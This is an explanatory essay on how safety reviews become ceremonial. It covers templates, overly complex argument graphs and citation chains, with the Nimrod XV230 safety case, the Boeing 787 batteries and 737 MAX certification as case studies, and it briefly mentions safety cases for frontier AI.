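# Ceremonial compliance in safety assurance: when templates, complex arguments and citations replace scrutiny

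## What a safety review is for, and how it becomes a ceremony

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. Aircraft passengers cannot inspect the wiring, and the official who licenses a nuclear plant cannot recalculate its coolant flow, so they rely on engineers who have examined these things and on others who have checked the engineers' work. In many industries, the builders of a dangerous system write a document arguing that it is safe, reviewers examine the document, and a regulator or board decides whether the system may go into service. Some AI developers have begun to write such documents about their most capable models.

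A review of this kind can fail because nobody carries it out or because somebody lies. It can also fail when everyone follows the procedure, the meetings take place and the signatures are genuine. Ceremonial compliance means carrying out a required safety activity in its proper form when its outcome no longer depends on whether the system is safe.

### Safety cases and their reviewers

A safety review usually examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Everyone should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them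 otherwise.

An invented case for a hospital infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, might look like this:

- Top claim: the pump is safe enough for giving painkillers to adults on a general ward.
  - Sub-claim A: the pump never delivers much more than the dose that the nurse has set.
    - Evidence 1: a bench test that measured the flow over 1,000 hours.
    - Evidence 2: an analysis of how the failure of each component would affect the flow.
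  - Sub-claim B: a nurse who sets a wrong dose notices in time to correct it.
    - Evidence 3: a trial in which 40 nurses used the pump on a simulated ward.

A reviewer can ask whether the bench test included a nearly flat battery, and whether the 40 nurses were as tired as nurses are at four in the morning. Even if the evidence is good, the two sub-claims may not establish the top claim, because a pump that stops without warning also harms the patient and neither sub-claim covers that.

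Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram called an argument graph. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid at the University of York, sets out one way to do this, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, the claims are "goals", a "strategy" breaks a goal into sub-goals, a "justification" gives the reason for the strategy, and a "solution" is the evidence at the bottom. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a similar scheme with plainer names. Both are meant to spare readers the work of finding the argument in a safety case written as ordinary prose. When Wilson and his colleagues read industrial safety cases of that kind, they always had to annotate and cross-reference them to extract the argument, though it often turned out to be convincing.

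Some regulators prefer safety cases to fixed rules, and Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use the example of a cliff to explain why. A prescriptive regulator requires a one-metre rail at the edge. A goal-based regulator requires the cliff's operator to stop people falling over, and lets the operator decide how. Two British reports, by Lord Robens in 1972 and by Lord Cullen in 1990 after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, pushed regulators towards goals. Under prescription, a company that has put up the rail has met its legal duty, and if somebody still falls, whoever wrote the rule is blamed. Rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new technology badly and may eventually keep companies from adopting better practice. Under goal-based regulation, a company can choose its own methods, but it must argue convincingly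 that they meet the goal, and the regulator must be able to judge that argument.

That second condition has proved hard to meet. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries, from railways to nuclear power. Cullen had wanted a safety case primarily to assure the operating company itself, and secondarily to meet the regulator's requirements. But critics, including the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, said safety cases had encouraged a "tick-box" attitude, nearly the same criticism reformers had made of the prescriptive rules. Buhl and colleagues concede that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few empirical studies support this view.

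Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer argues that its AI model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer lists the dangerous capabilities that a catastrophe would require and offers test results showing that the model lacks each one. Buhl and colleagues add that the case must show not only that the developer followed its own safety policy, but also why following it keeps the risk acceptable. A reviewer who checks only that the developer followed the policy can miss that the policy no longer serves its purpose.

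### Ceremony without deceit

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations kept adding departments, programmes and written procedures when researchers kept finding that the daily work did not follow them. They argued that formal structure gives an organisation legitimacy. An organisation with the proper offices and procedures looks rational and responsible to courts, funders and the public, whether or not the procedures improve the work. They called the shared beliefs behind such structures myths, meaning that people take them for granted without asking what they achieve.

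Close inspection is then a threat, because it would record the gap between procedure and work. So organisations let the two diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They replace goals with categories ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), keep data on results out of view, and turn inspection itself into a ceremony. Accrediting bodies and government agencies co-operate by accepting credentials at face value. These practices thrive where results are hard to judge, and safety is an extreme example, since an unsafe system may run for years without an accident. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", and they decline to say whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

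Twenty years later the accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, described an explosion of checking in Britain and North America, as medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones. According to a summary of his later work, prepared for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, organisations had to make their risk management auditable, which led to box-ticking and to more attention for risks that were easy to audit than for difficult ones.

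In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) apply the idea to industrial safety. By "safety work" they mean activity whose main purpose is managing safety, and by "the safety of work" the actual prevention of injury. Prevention is very hard to measure, so people use evidence of safety work instead. In a talk to Australian inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) counted safety cases as safety work, along with risk assessments and the "safety moments" that open meetings. People do these things partly to satisfy outsiders, partly to show themselves that they care and partly to keep a management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. But Rae and Provan argue that without safety work, an organisation could not persuade others that it was doing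 enough, and would have to stop operating.

These theories concern whole organisations, but a reviewer needs a way to say that nobody learned anything from a particular test or review. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call an activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". To find instances, they searched the records of four disasters and near-disasters for activities that people had carried out and expected to yield information about safety, but that did not change the decision-makers' beliefs.

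Their classification also separates ceremony from other failures. They exclude required activities that nobody performed, which is plain non-compliance, and activities that revealed a problem but led to no effective response. They note that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA spent heavily on identifying safety problems but resisted believing that there were any. Ceremony also differs from fraud. A manufacturer who forges a test certificate knows something that the reader of the certificate does not, but in a ceremony there may be no such secret, and an investigator may find that nobody lied. Ceremony can still turn into deception if an inspector discovers that the inspection cannot detect defects and keeps signing.

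### What a pass is worth

Rae and Alexander observe that regulators typically assume an activity able to demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger. One can quantify this assumption by asking how much more likely a pass is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe.

Ratio = (chance that a safe system passes) ÷ (chance that an unsafe system passes)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is safe after it passes a review are the odds before the review multiplied by the ratio of the review's pass rate for safe systems to its pass rate for unsafe ones. Suppose a board is 90% confident that a system is safe before the review, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the review passes 95% of safe systems and 9.5% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 10. A pass raises the odds to 90 to 1, or about 98.9%, while a failure lowers the board's confidence to about 33%. If the review instead passes 95% of both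 safe and unsafe systems, the ratio is 1, and the board's confidence stays at 90% whether the system passes or fails, however long the document is.

How much a pass should raise the board's confidence depends mostly on how likely an unsafe system is to pass. If a review passes every safe system and half the unsafe ones, a safe system is only twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the board's confidence that the system is safe from 90% to 94.7%.

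Rae and Alexander describe a real inspection with a ratio of about 1. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned each battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and had rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was set too low to show either defect, so a battery with one of these defects was as likely to pass as a battery without.

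The scanner is an unusually clear case. Usually nobody can measure how often unsafe systems pass, because nobody knows which systems are unsafe. Rae and Alexander suggest counting how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or an operation. This is a useful but rough sign, since a rigorous review of several safe systems will also change very little. It also helps to ask what finding would have caused a system to fail the review, and whether anyone wrote that down beforehand. The ratio measures only how strongly a pass supports the claim that a system is safe. Engineers may find and fix a fault while writing the safety case, which makes the system safer even if the review that follows involves no real scrutiny.

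### Three routes to a ratio near 1

Template completion is the simplest way for a review to become a ceremony. The maker of the infusion pump takes the structure of last year's safety case and fills in the blanks for the new model. The reviewer confirms that every heading has an entry, but the headings are as easy to fill in for a dangerous pump as for a safe one. Templates remind authors of what they might forget, and they can make reuse more orderly. Wilson and colleagues complained that companies building similar systems reused earlier safety material too haphazardly. But templates do harm when people examine only what a generic form calls for. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a standard decision tree determined which tests to run on the cement sealing the well. A team was on the rig ready to run a further test but, following the tree,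 flew back to shore without running it. Rae and Alexander judge the tree too generic to have allowed for local conditions.

Deference to complexity begins when a reviewer cannot follow an argument to the end. Suppose the pump's argument graph has grown to 400 boxes, one of which contains a fatal error, and the reviewer has time to examine 40 picked at random. Even if the reviewer catches every error in those 40, an unsafe pump will pass nine times in ten. A safe pump is then only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a board that was 90% confident in the pump's safety before the review should be about 91% confident after it. The size of the graph will probably make the board feel much surer than that. Sujan and colleagues found that inexperience with safety cases can lead companies to write overly complex and unfocused ones, mainly for the sake of compliance. Notation can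 make things worse, since authors and reviewers who are busy getting the symbols right may stop attending to what the symbols mean.

In a citation chain, each document supports a claim by pointing to an earlier one. The claim gathers endorsements, but the original test or observation behind it stays the same. The 787 batteries show this too. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell in a development unit to cause a short circuit, at a temperature below the battery's maximum operating temperature. From that test, the only one of its kind it had documented, it concluded that a short in one cell would not spread to the others. Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing used Thales's analysis. When the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's analysis, there were already three favourable findings behind it. Rae and Alexander call the result an inverted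 pyramid, which in this case rested on a single nail test.

Suppose the odds that a system is safe start at 9 to 1, and three reviewers each report a favourable finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who treats the findings as independent will raise the odds to 9,000 to 1. If the second and third reviewers only repeated the first, the odds are 90 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about a hundred times what that person believes.

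### Why capable people go along

This can happen even when the engineers are good, since the pressures Rae and Alexander describe are ordinary ones. They rightly offer their account of the causes as cautious hypotheses, because they chose four heavily investigated failures and had no set of successful projects to compare them with.

Project managers plan schedules on the assumption that the review will find nothing, so a reviewer who finds something takes up time that nobody has set aside. An odd result can mean a fault in the system or a fault in the test, and blaming the test is far more convenient. The Deepwater Horizon's crew expected a routine check to come out well. When pressure rose in the drill pipe during a test that should have shown none, they attributed it to a previously unknown "bladder effect" and, after a differently arranged test, declared the well sound.

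Even rich organisations run short of expertise. An engineer who modelled the foam strike on the shuttle Columbia in 2003 had used the software only twice before and had misgivings about using it on a piece of foam like that one. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found many safety professionals who could not say what a given task was meant to achieve.

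Lastly, responsibility spreads until nobody holds it. In 2009 the Australian government paid to insulate private homes, and four young installers died within months, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples. Officials had assured the minister that there was a "comprehensive risk assessment". At the royal commission that followed, the consultants said they had only run a process in which the department identified the risks, while the department's staff said they had hired the consultants as the experts.

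## The Nimrod safety case and the loss of aircraft XV230

Responsibility spread in much the same way among three British organisations that worked on the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with a third organisation advising them. They had listed the hazard that later destroyed XV230 and recorded it as tolerable.

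In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes of the loss. He and his team spent about 20 months interviewing hundreds of witnesses and carrying out other work, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is unusually blunt for an official inquiry.

### A hot duct among the fuel pipes

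XV230 had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds the crew had two warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in another compartment. They sent a distress call and turned for Kandahar, but about six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire. It had started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

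The heat came from the cross-feed duct. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), this pipe carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969 and ran it through a compartment close to fuel pipes. British Aerospace added a second hot duct in about 1979 to supply an extra cooling pack, and permanently fitted in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concludes that all three changes played a crucial part in the loss (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary).

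Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so Haddon-Cave had to infer where the fuel had come from. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely, and he rejected the coroner's different conclusion. He had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. A safety case would not have needed to settle the source of the fuel, since either kind of leak was so dangerous only because the same compartment contained metal at about 400 degrees.

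### How the hazard went from "Open" to "Tolerable"

BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that looked after the aircraft, carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod's was already under way.

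To build a safety case, engineers list everything that could go wrong, estimate how bad and how likely each event would be, and then reduce the risk or justify accepting it. A hazard is "Open" while that work is unfinished, and "Unclassified" until somebody assigns it a level of risk. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards Open and 30% Unclassified. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire started by the cross-feed duct, was in both. Haddon-Cave writes that the safety case missed the key dangers. It did list this one, but nobody assessed it properly.

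At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation for "further work". This went beyond ceremonial compliance to concealment. But Haddon-Cave also blames the project team and QinetiQ for failing to read BAE Systems' reports properly, which implies that a careful reader would have noticed the unfinished work.

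The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, with too little supervision. It also failed to follow its own safety management plan or to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ never clarified its role as "independent advisor" and sent somebody poorly briefed to the critical meeting. It later signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports, so its signature was no evidence that the work was sound.

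The project team then had to "sentence" the outstanding hazards, that is, decide whether each risk was acceptable. It classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". Risk tables usually combine severity with likelihood, so even a catastrophe can be classed as tolerable if its likelihood is rated low enough. The classification then depends on the evidence for that rating, and Haddon-Cave considered the team's basis for it inadequate and unrealistic.

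In November 2004, four months before the project team completed the safety case, the duct that British Aerospace had added in 1979 burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a warning.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's explanation is that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To them, the safety case was only paperwork for a conclusion they had already reached. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a commentary on the review, highlights his description of the work as archaeology. The people preparing the safety case dug up old design data to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, and did little fresh analysis. Such a search is unlikely to reveal a flaw that the original designers overlooked, since they would not have written it down.

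Thirty years of flying is still evidence, and we can roughly estimate its strength. If a fleet has flown N hours without a particular kind of accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour. At that rate, the fleet would have had a 5% chance of avoiding such an accident for N hours. For a hypothetical fleet that has flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, the rate could still be one in 100,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet would lose an average of one aircraft to fire in its next 100,000 hours.

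The Nimrod's 30-year record was weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests, because the aircraft and its use had changed. When BAE Systems began the safety case, the permanent refuelling equipment had been in service for only about 12 years, and the RAF had been flying its Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s, including in Kosovo. The record also contained warnings, but fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become so familiar that they no longer alarmed anyone, which Haddon-Cave calls "the normalization of deviance". He adds that managers had neither monitored trends in leaks nor analysed past duct failures (in a chapter of his review posted online by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association).

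The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, knew the aircraft better than anyone, but they had no part in drawing up the safety case and very few of them knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The people who did take part worked under pressure to save money. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a former senior officer told the inquiry that an ambitious person once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of the budget.

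Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have led the ministry to deal with the fire risk, and that XV230 would not have been lost. He may well be right, but a project team that understood H73 would still have had to find the money and the will to fix it, and he describes the organisation as distracted from safety by cuts.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave uses the phrase "paper safety" for a culture in which people produce documents, coloured diagrams and slides at the expense of real safety. The Nimrod team signed off its safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He thought that military safety cases in general had gone the same way, and Haddon-Cave lists twelve faults:

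1. They are too long, sometimes because consultants have an invoice to justify or want the report to land on the desk with a thud.
2. They use obscure language.
3. They give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. For old equipment, they often consist of design and compliance documents from decades past.
5. Project teams routinely outsource them to consultants who may never have seen the equipment.
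6. The people who operate and maintain the equipment contribute too little.
7. They cost more than the risks in question can justify.
8. They describe an old aircraft as its designers drew it, and ignore its wear.
9. Authors write them only to comply, in a format so mechanical that secretaries at consulting firms have prepared some of them.
10. Auditors examine how the authors produced the document and pay little attention to what is in it.
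11. Authors argue that the equipment is safe and do not ask what might make it unsafe.
12. Once finished, they sit on a shelf where the people who could use them cannot easily get at them.

A long, obscure and expensive safety case wastes money and puts readers off, but it can still be right about the aircraft. It is worse to write one only to comply, audit only the process or assume from the start that the aircraft is safe, because a dangerous aircraft then passes about as easily as a safe one.

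Lord Cullen, who had earlier investigated Piper Alpha, had already heard much the same about the railways after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. One senior inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was completely ineffective. A former inspector, Major Holden, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod safety case.

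Tim Kelly, one of the York engineers who developed GSN, described "apologetic" safety cases in a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends. To avoid a redesign, the writer of such a case admits that something does not quite work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable. Kelly also complained that organisations too often lack people with the skill to challenge a safety case rather than write one.

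### Risk cases and a new authority

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep the idea of a safety case but change its name, its authors and its size. Each type of aircraft would have one concise "Risk Case" for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. The regulator or the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He summed up the style he wanted in the acronym SHAPED:

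- Succinct
- Home-grown
- Accessible
- Proportionate
- Easy to understand
- Document-lite

He chose the new name to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and that they should not assume safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who had similar concerns, thought authors should argue that the risks are under control and say where work remains, rather than claim that the system is safe. Sujan and colleagues later proposed something similar for hospitals, where they thought a safety case would be more useful for setting out the risks than for showing a regulator that safety is acceptable.

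The six SHAPED principles would have fixed many of the twelve faults, but they concern how a document is written and who writes it. RAF staff who were sure that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have produced a short, clear, home-grown risk case that satisfied all six and still called H73 tolerable. To guard against this, Haddon-Cave relied on a "questioning culture" and on regulators independent of the people who operate the aircraft. His proposals on authorship are hard to reconcile with that independence, because he wanted the regulator to own the risk case and allowed it to help with the writing, and a regulator that does so must later judge its own work.

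The Government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons how it would carry them out. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists his main subjects as a new military aviation authority, the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry. Haddon-Cave praised the "speed and thoroughness" of the response. By 2013 the Military Aviation Authority was operating, and he thought it was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation, though he was judging the results of his own advice.

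The new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for the people who prepare these documents, calls them "Air System Safety Cases". The Ministry of Defence also keeps the old term in its general procedure, and Haddon-Cave went back to it himself in his 2017 speech. But his criticisms are still part of official guidance. The manual uses the Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings and traps he described. The ministry's procedure also has a section on what to do if a safety case shows that the system is not safe enough, a result that nobody working on the Nimrod seems to have expected. This guidance is useful, but it does not prove that reviewers now read the reports before they sign them.

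### Should engineers argue that a system is safe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further than Haddon-Cave. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification and regulation, she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and explain away the rest. An engineer who must show that an infusion pump is safe will collect the tests it passed, while one who must show that it is unsafe will try it with a nearly flat battery and a tired nurse. Leveson therefore wanted engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe.

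The Nimrod case supports her argument up to a point, and Haddon-Cave makes a similar complaint when he calls safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. But the assignment was not the only source of bias. People also believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because of its flying record, and they might have gone on believing it whatever anyone had asked them to show. Looking for danger can also become a ceremony. BAE Systems' engineers listed hazards, including H73, but the later stages of the work made it look harmless on paper.

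Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant who was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, replied to Leveson in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review named after her paper. He objects that she relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed version of a safety case regime, and argues that one bad regime does not discredit safety cases in general. He agrees that confirmation bias is a real danger, and says that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on rigorously challenging the safety cases that companies submit. He also argues that prescriptive rules share the problem of proving safety, since they amount to telling a company that it will be safe if it follows them.

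Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim. He is right to ask for a source, but the figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory offshore, so they cannot show whether safety cases improved or worsened safety. He also disputes her comparison with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, arguing that detailed rules suit a fleet with a few classes of vessel and a single operator, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies.

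Wilkinson helped to develop the British regime in the 1990s and to design Australia's offshore regulator, so he knew these regimes well but also had a stake in defending them. His defence holds only where somebody challenges the safety case. On the Nimrod, the project team and QinetiQ were responsible for doing that, and neither did. He and Leveson could probably agree that a safety case nobody challenges is worth little. They disagree about whether a good regulator can make up for the authors' bias afterwards, or whether the authors have to start by looking for ways the system could kill someone.

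### How little anyone has tested

Both sides accept that rigorous studies are scarce. Wilkinson relies mainly on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases had improved the identification and control of hazards, and in some companies they had prompted the first systematic look at operations. Opinion on safety culture was mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered "perceived" benefits and disadvantages, the word used in its title, and such perceptions can be wrong, as they were when the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case believed it was in order.

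In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for stronger evidence and found very little. They work at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed much of the method, so they are unlikely to be hostile to it. In the main study they could cite, Rinehart and colleagues (2017) drew on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience, and identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, a broader term that covers safety cases. One claim is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Another is that they offer a robust way to establish due diligence, though a company could do that with a document that taught its engineers nothing.

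The lack of tests is understandable. Major accidents are rare, so a regulator could wait decades for enough of them to compare two regimes. Wilkinson notes that counting ordinary workplace injuries does not help, because they do not track the risk of a major disaster. Companies seldom share their safety cases, and no manager will pay to put the same system through two forms of assurance so that researchers can compare them. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities are equally untested.

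Habli and colleagues also think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions, rather than just whether they work. A safety case always has some effect, if only because it uses money that could have gone to another safety activity, such as meeting detailed industry-specific standards. They want researchers to propose rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do, including some unflattering ones, and then watch engineers at work to see which explanation fits.

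One proposed explanation for why safety cases help is that writing them makes engineers understand their own system better. If so, much of the benefit comes from the manual work that researchers often treat as a weakness and try to automate. The ministry would then have given up much of the value of the Nimrod safety case before anyone misclassified a hazard, because it outsourced the first two phases and left out the engineers at Kinloss.

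Buhl and colleagues had little more evidence in 2024. Researchers could gather some of what is missing without waiting for an accident. They could plant known hazards in realistic safety cases, give the cases to experienced reviewers, and count the hazards the reviewers find. They could also record how many reviewers read the reports.

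## Arguments too complex to check: the Boeing 737 MAX and argument graphs

A careful reader of BAE Systems' reports could have noticed that the company had never finished assessing Hazard H73, but careful reading of any one document would not have been enough to find the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified this airliner in March 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

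### How MCAS outgrew its safety documents

Boeing put MCAS on the MAX mainly so that the aircraft would handle acceptably in tight turns at high speed. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had analysed Revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update its safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case, and the panel found no documented safety analysis of the later versions. Boeing also left the extension out of its certification plans.

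The FAA reviewed the MAX as a change to an older 737, and Boeing submitted many documents as revisions of the old ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. Nobody assessed MCAS as one complete function. The panel thought the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that disconnected groups within the process had each heard about only parts of it.

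The rules also directed attention to whatever had changed and whatever the change affected. The sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air fell into neither category, although MCAS acted on the reading of a single one. The panel therefore wanted reviewers to look at "areas affecting a change" as well.

### What Boeing did not pass on

The FAA's documents lacked some of what it needed to know. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describe a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a result he found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, and the rules did not require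 it to.

A 2013 email also records a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, speed trim, to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. One of the Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed with it. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns within the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and receiving false sensor data, but did not relay them to the FAA.

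Complexity explains why people at the FAA could each know something about MCAS without understanding it, but not why they never heard about the ten-second test, which even perfectly organised submissions would have left out. The plan to call MCAS "speed trim" is partly a case of complexity and partly one of omission, since a new function is easier to overlook under an old name.

Some failures had simpler causes. The FAA initially reviewed safety documents related to MCAS itself, then delegated the review to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing organisation that did the delegated work had about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but the panel knew in hindsight which of the aircraft's many functions to examine.

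### Why engineers draw graphs

Engineers introduced argument graphs partly to deal with scattered documents like these. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, dates the idea of a structured safety case to the 1970s. Such a case had to include an argument explaining how the design and the tests together made the system safe. GSN and CAE followed in the 1990s and gave the argument itself a structure.

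Where there was no argument graph, Wilson and colleagues had seen engineers keep the detailed evidence in separate documents, so that only rigorous human review could keep the links between them correct. Calculations often came without their formulas or assumptions. Different analyses of the same system contradicted each other, and a few key people kept much of the reasoning in their heads. With a graph, an assessor who doubts a test result can follow the lines upwards to see which claims depend on it. Wilson and colleagues thought it was perhaps more important that the developer would probably find the flaw before the assessor did.

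GSN might have helped with MCAS. Its "constraints" limit how engineers may meet a goal, and Wilson and colleagues give the example that no single failure may lead to a hazard. If Boeing had drawn MCAS under that constraint, a reviewer might have asked why it relied on one sensor. But somebody would have had to redraw the graph after the flight tests. A graph of Revision C would have been as out of date as the safety assessment, and its neatness might have made that harder to notice.

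The size of an argument causes a different problem. Besides the four basic elements of GSN and its constraints, authors can add models of the system, rejected alternatives and the criteria for meeting a goal. Each addition records something an engineer would otherwise have kept in mind, but it also gives the reviewer one more thing to check.

Checking each box separately may not be enough either. The danger in the MAX came from combining an unchanged sensor with new software. A graph with 20 boxes contains 190 possible pairs, and one with 400 boxes contains 79,800, which would take a reviewer 1,330 hours at a minute per pair. The lines are supposed to make this unnecessary by showing which boxes bear on each other, but they show only the connections that the authors thought of, so a reviewer who follows the lines can miss the same connections the authors missed.

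Dividing the work among reviewers helps only if the branches are separate. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that authors may establish a claim in one place and use it in many others, so the graph is no longer a tree. Two reviewers may then both rely on a shared claim, each believing that the other has examined it. The FAA's disconnected groups had a similar problem with ordinary documents.

### When every box is true and the argument is wrong

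An argument can also fail in the step from one claim to the next. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments. They based it on lists of fallacies from logic and on fallacies they had found in a survey of real safety arguments, and they wrote it for engineers who might have no training in logic. Their categories include circular reasoning, unsupported assertion and the omission of key evidence. A safety case for the infusion pump would be circular if it argued that the alarm is reliable because nurses respond to it, and that nurses respond to it because it is reliable. In a large graph, these two claims could be so far apart that no reviewer notices the circularity.

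Greenwell and colleagues examined too few documents to show how common such fallacies are. A fallacious argument may also have a true conclusion. Reviewers still need to see the reasoning, because without it they cannot tell a sound case from an unsound one written by the same competent-looking team.

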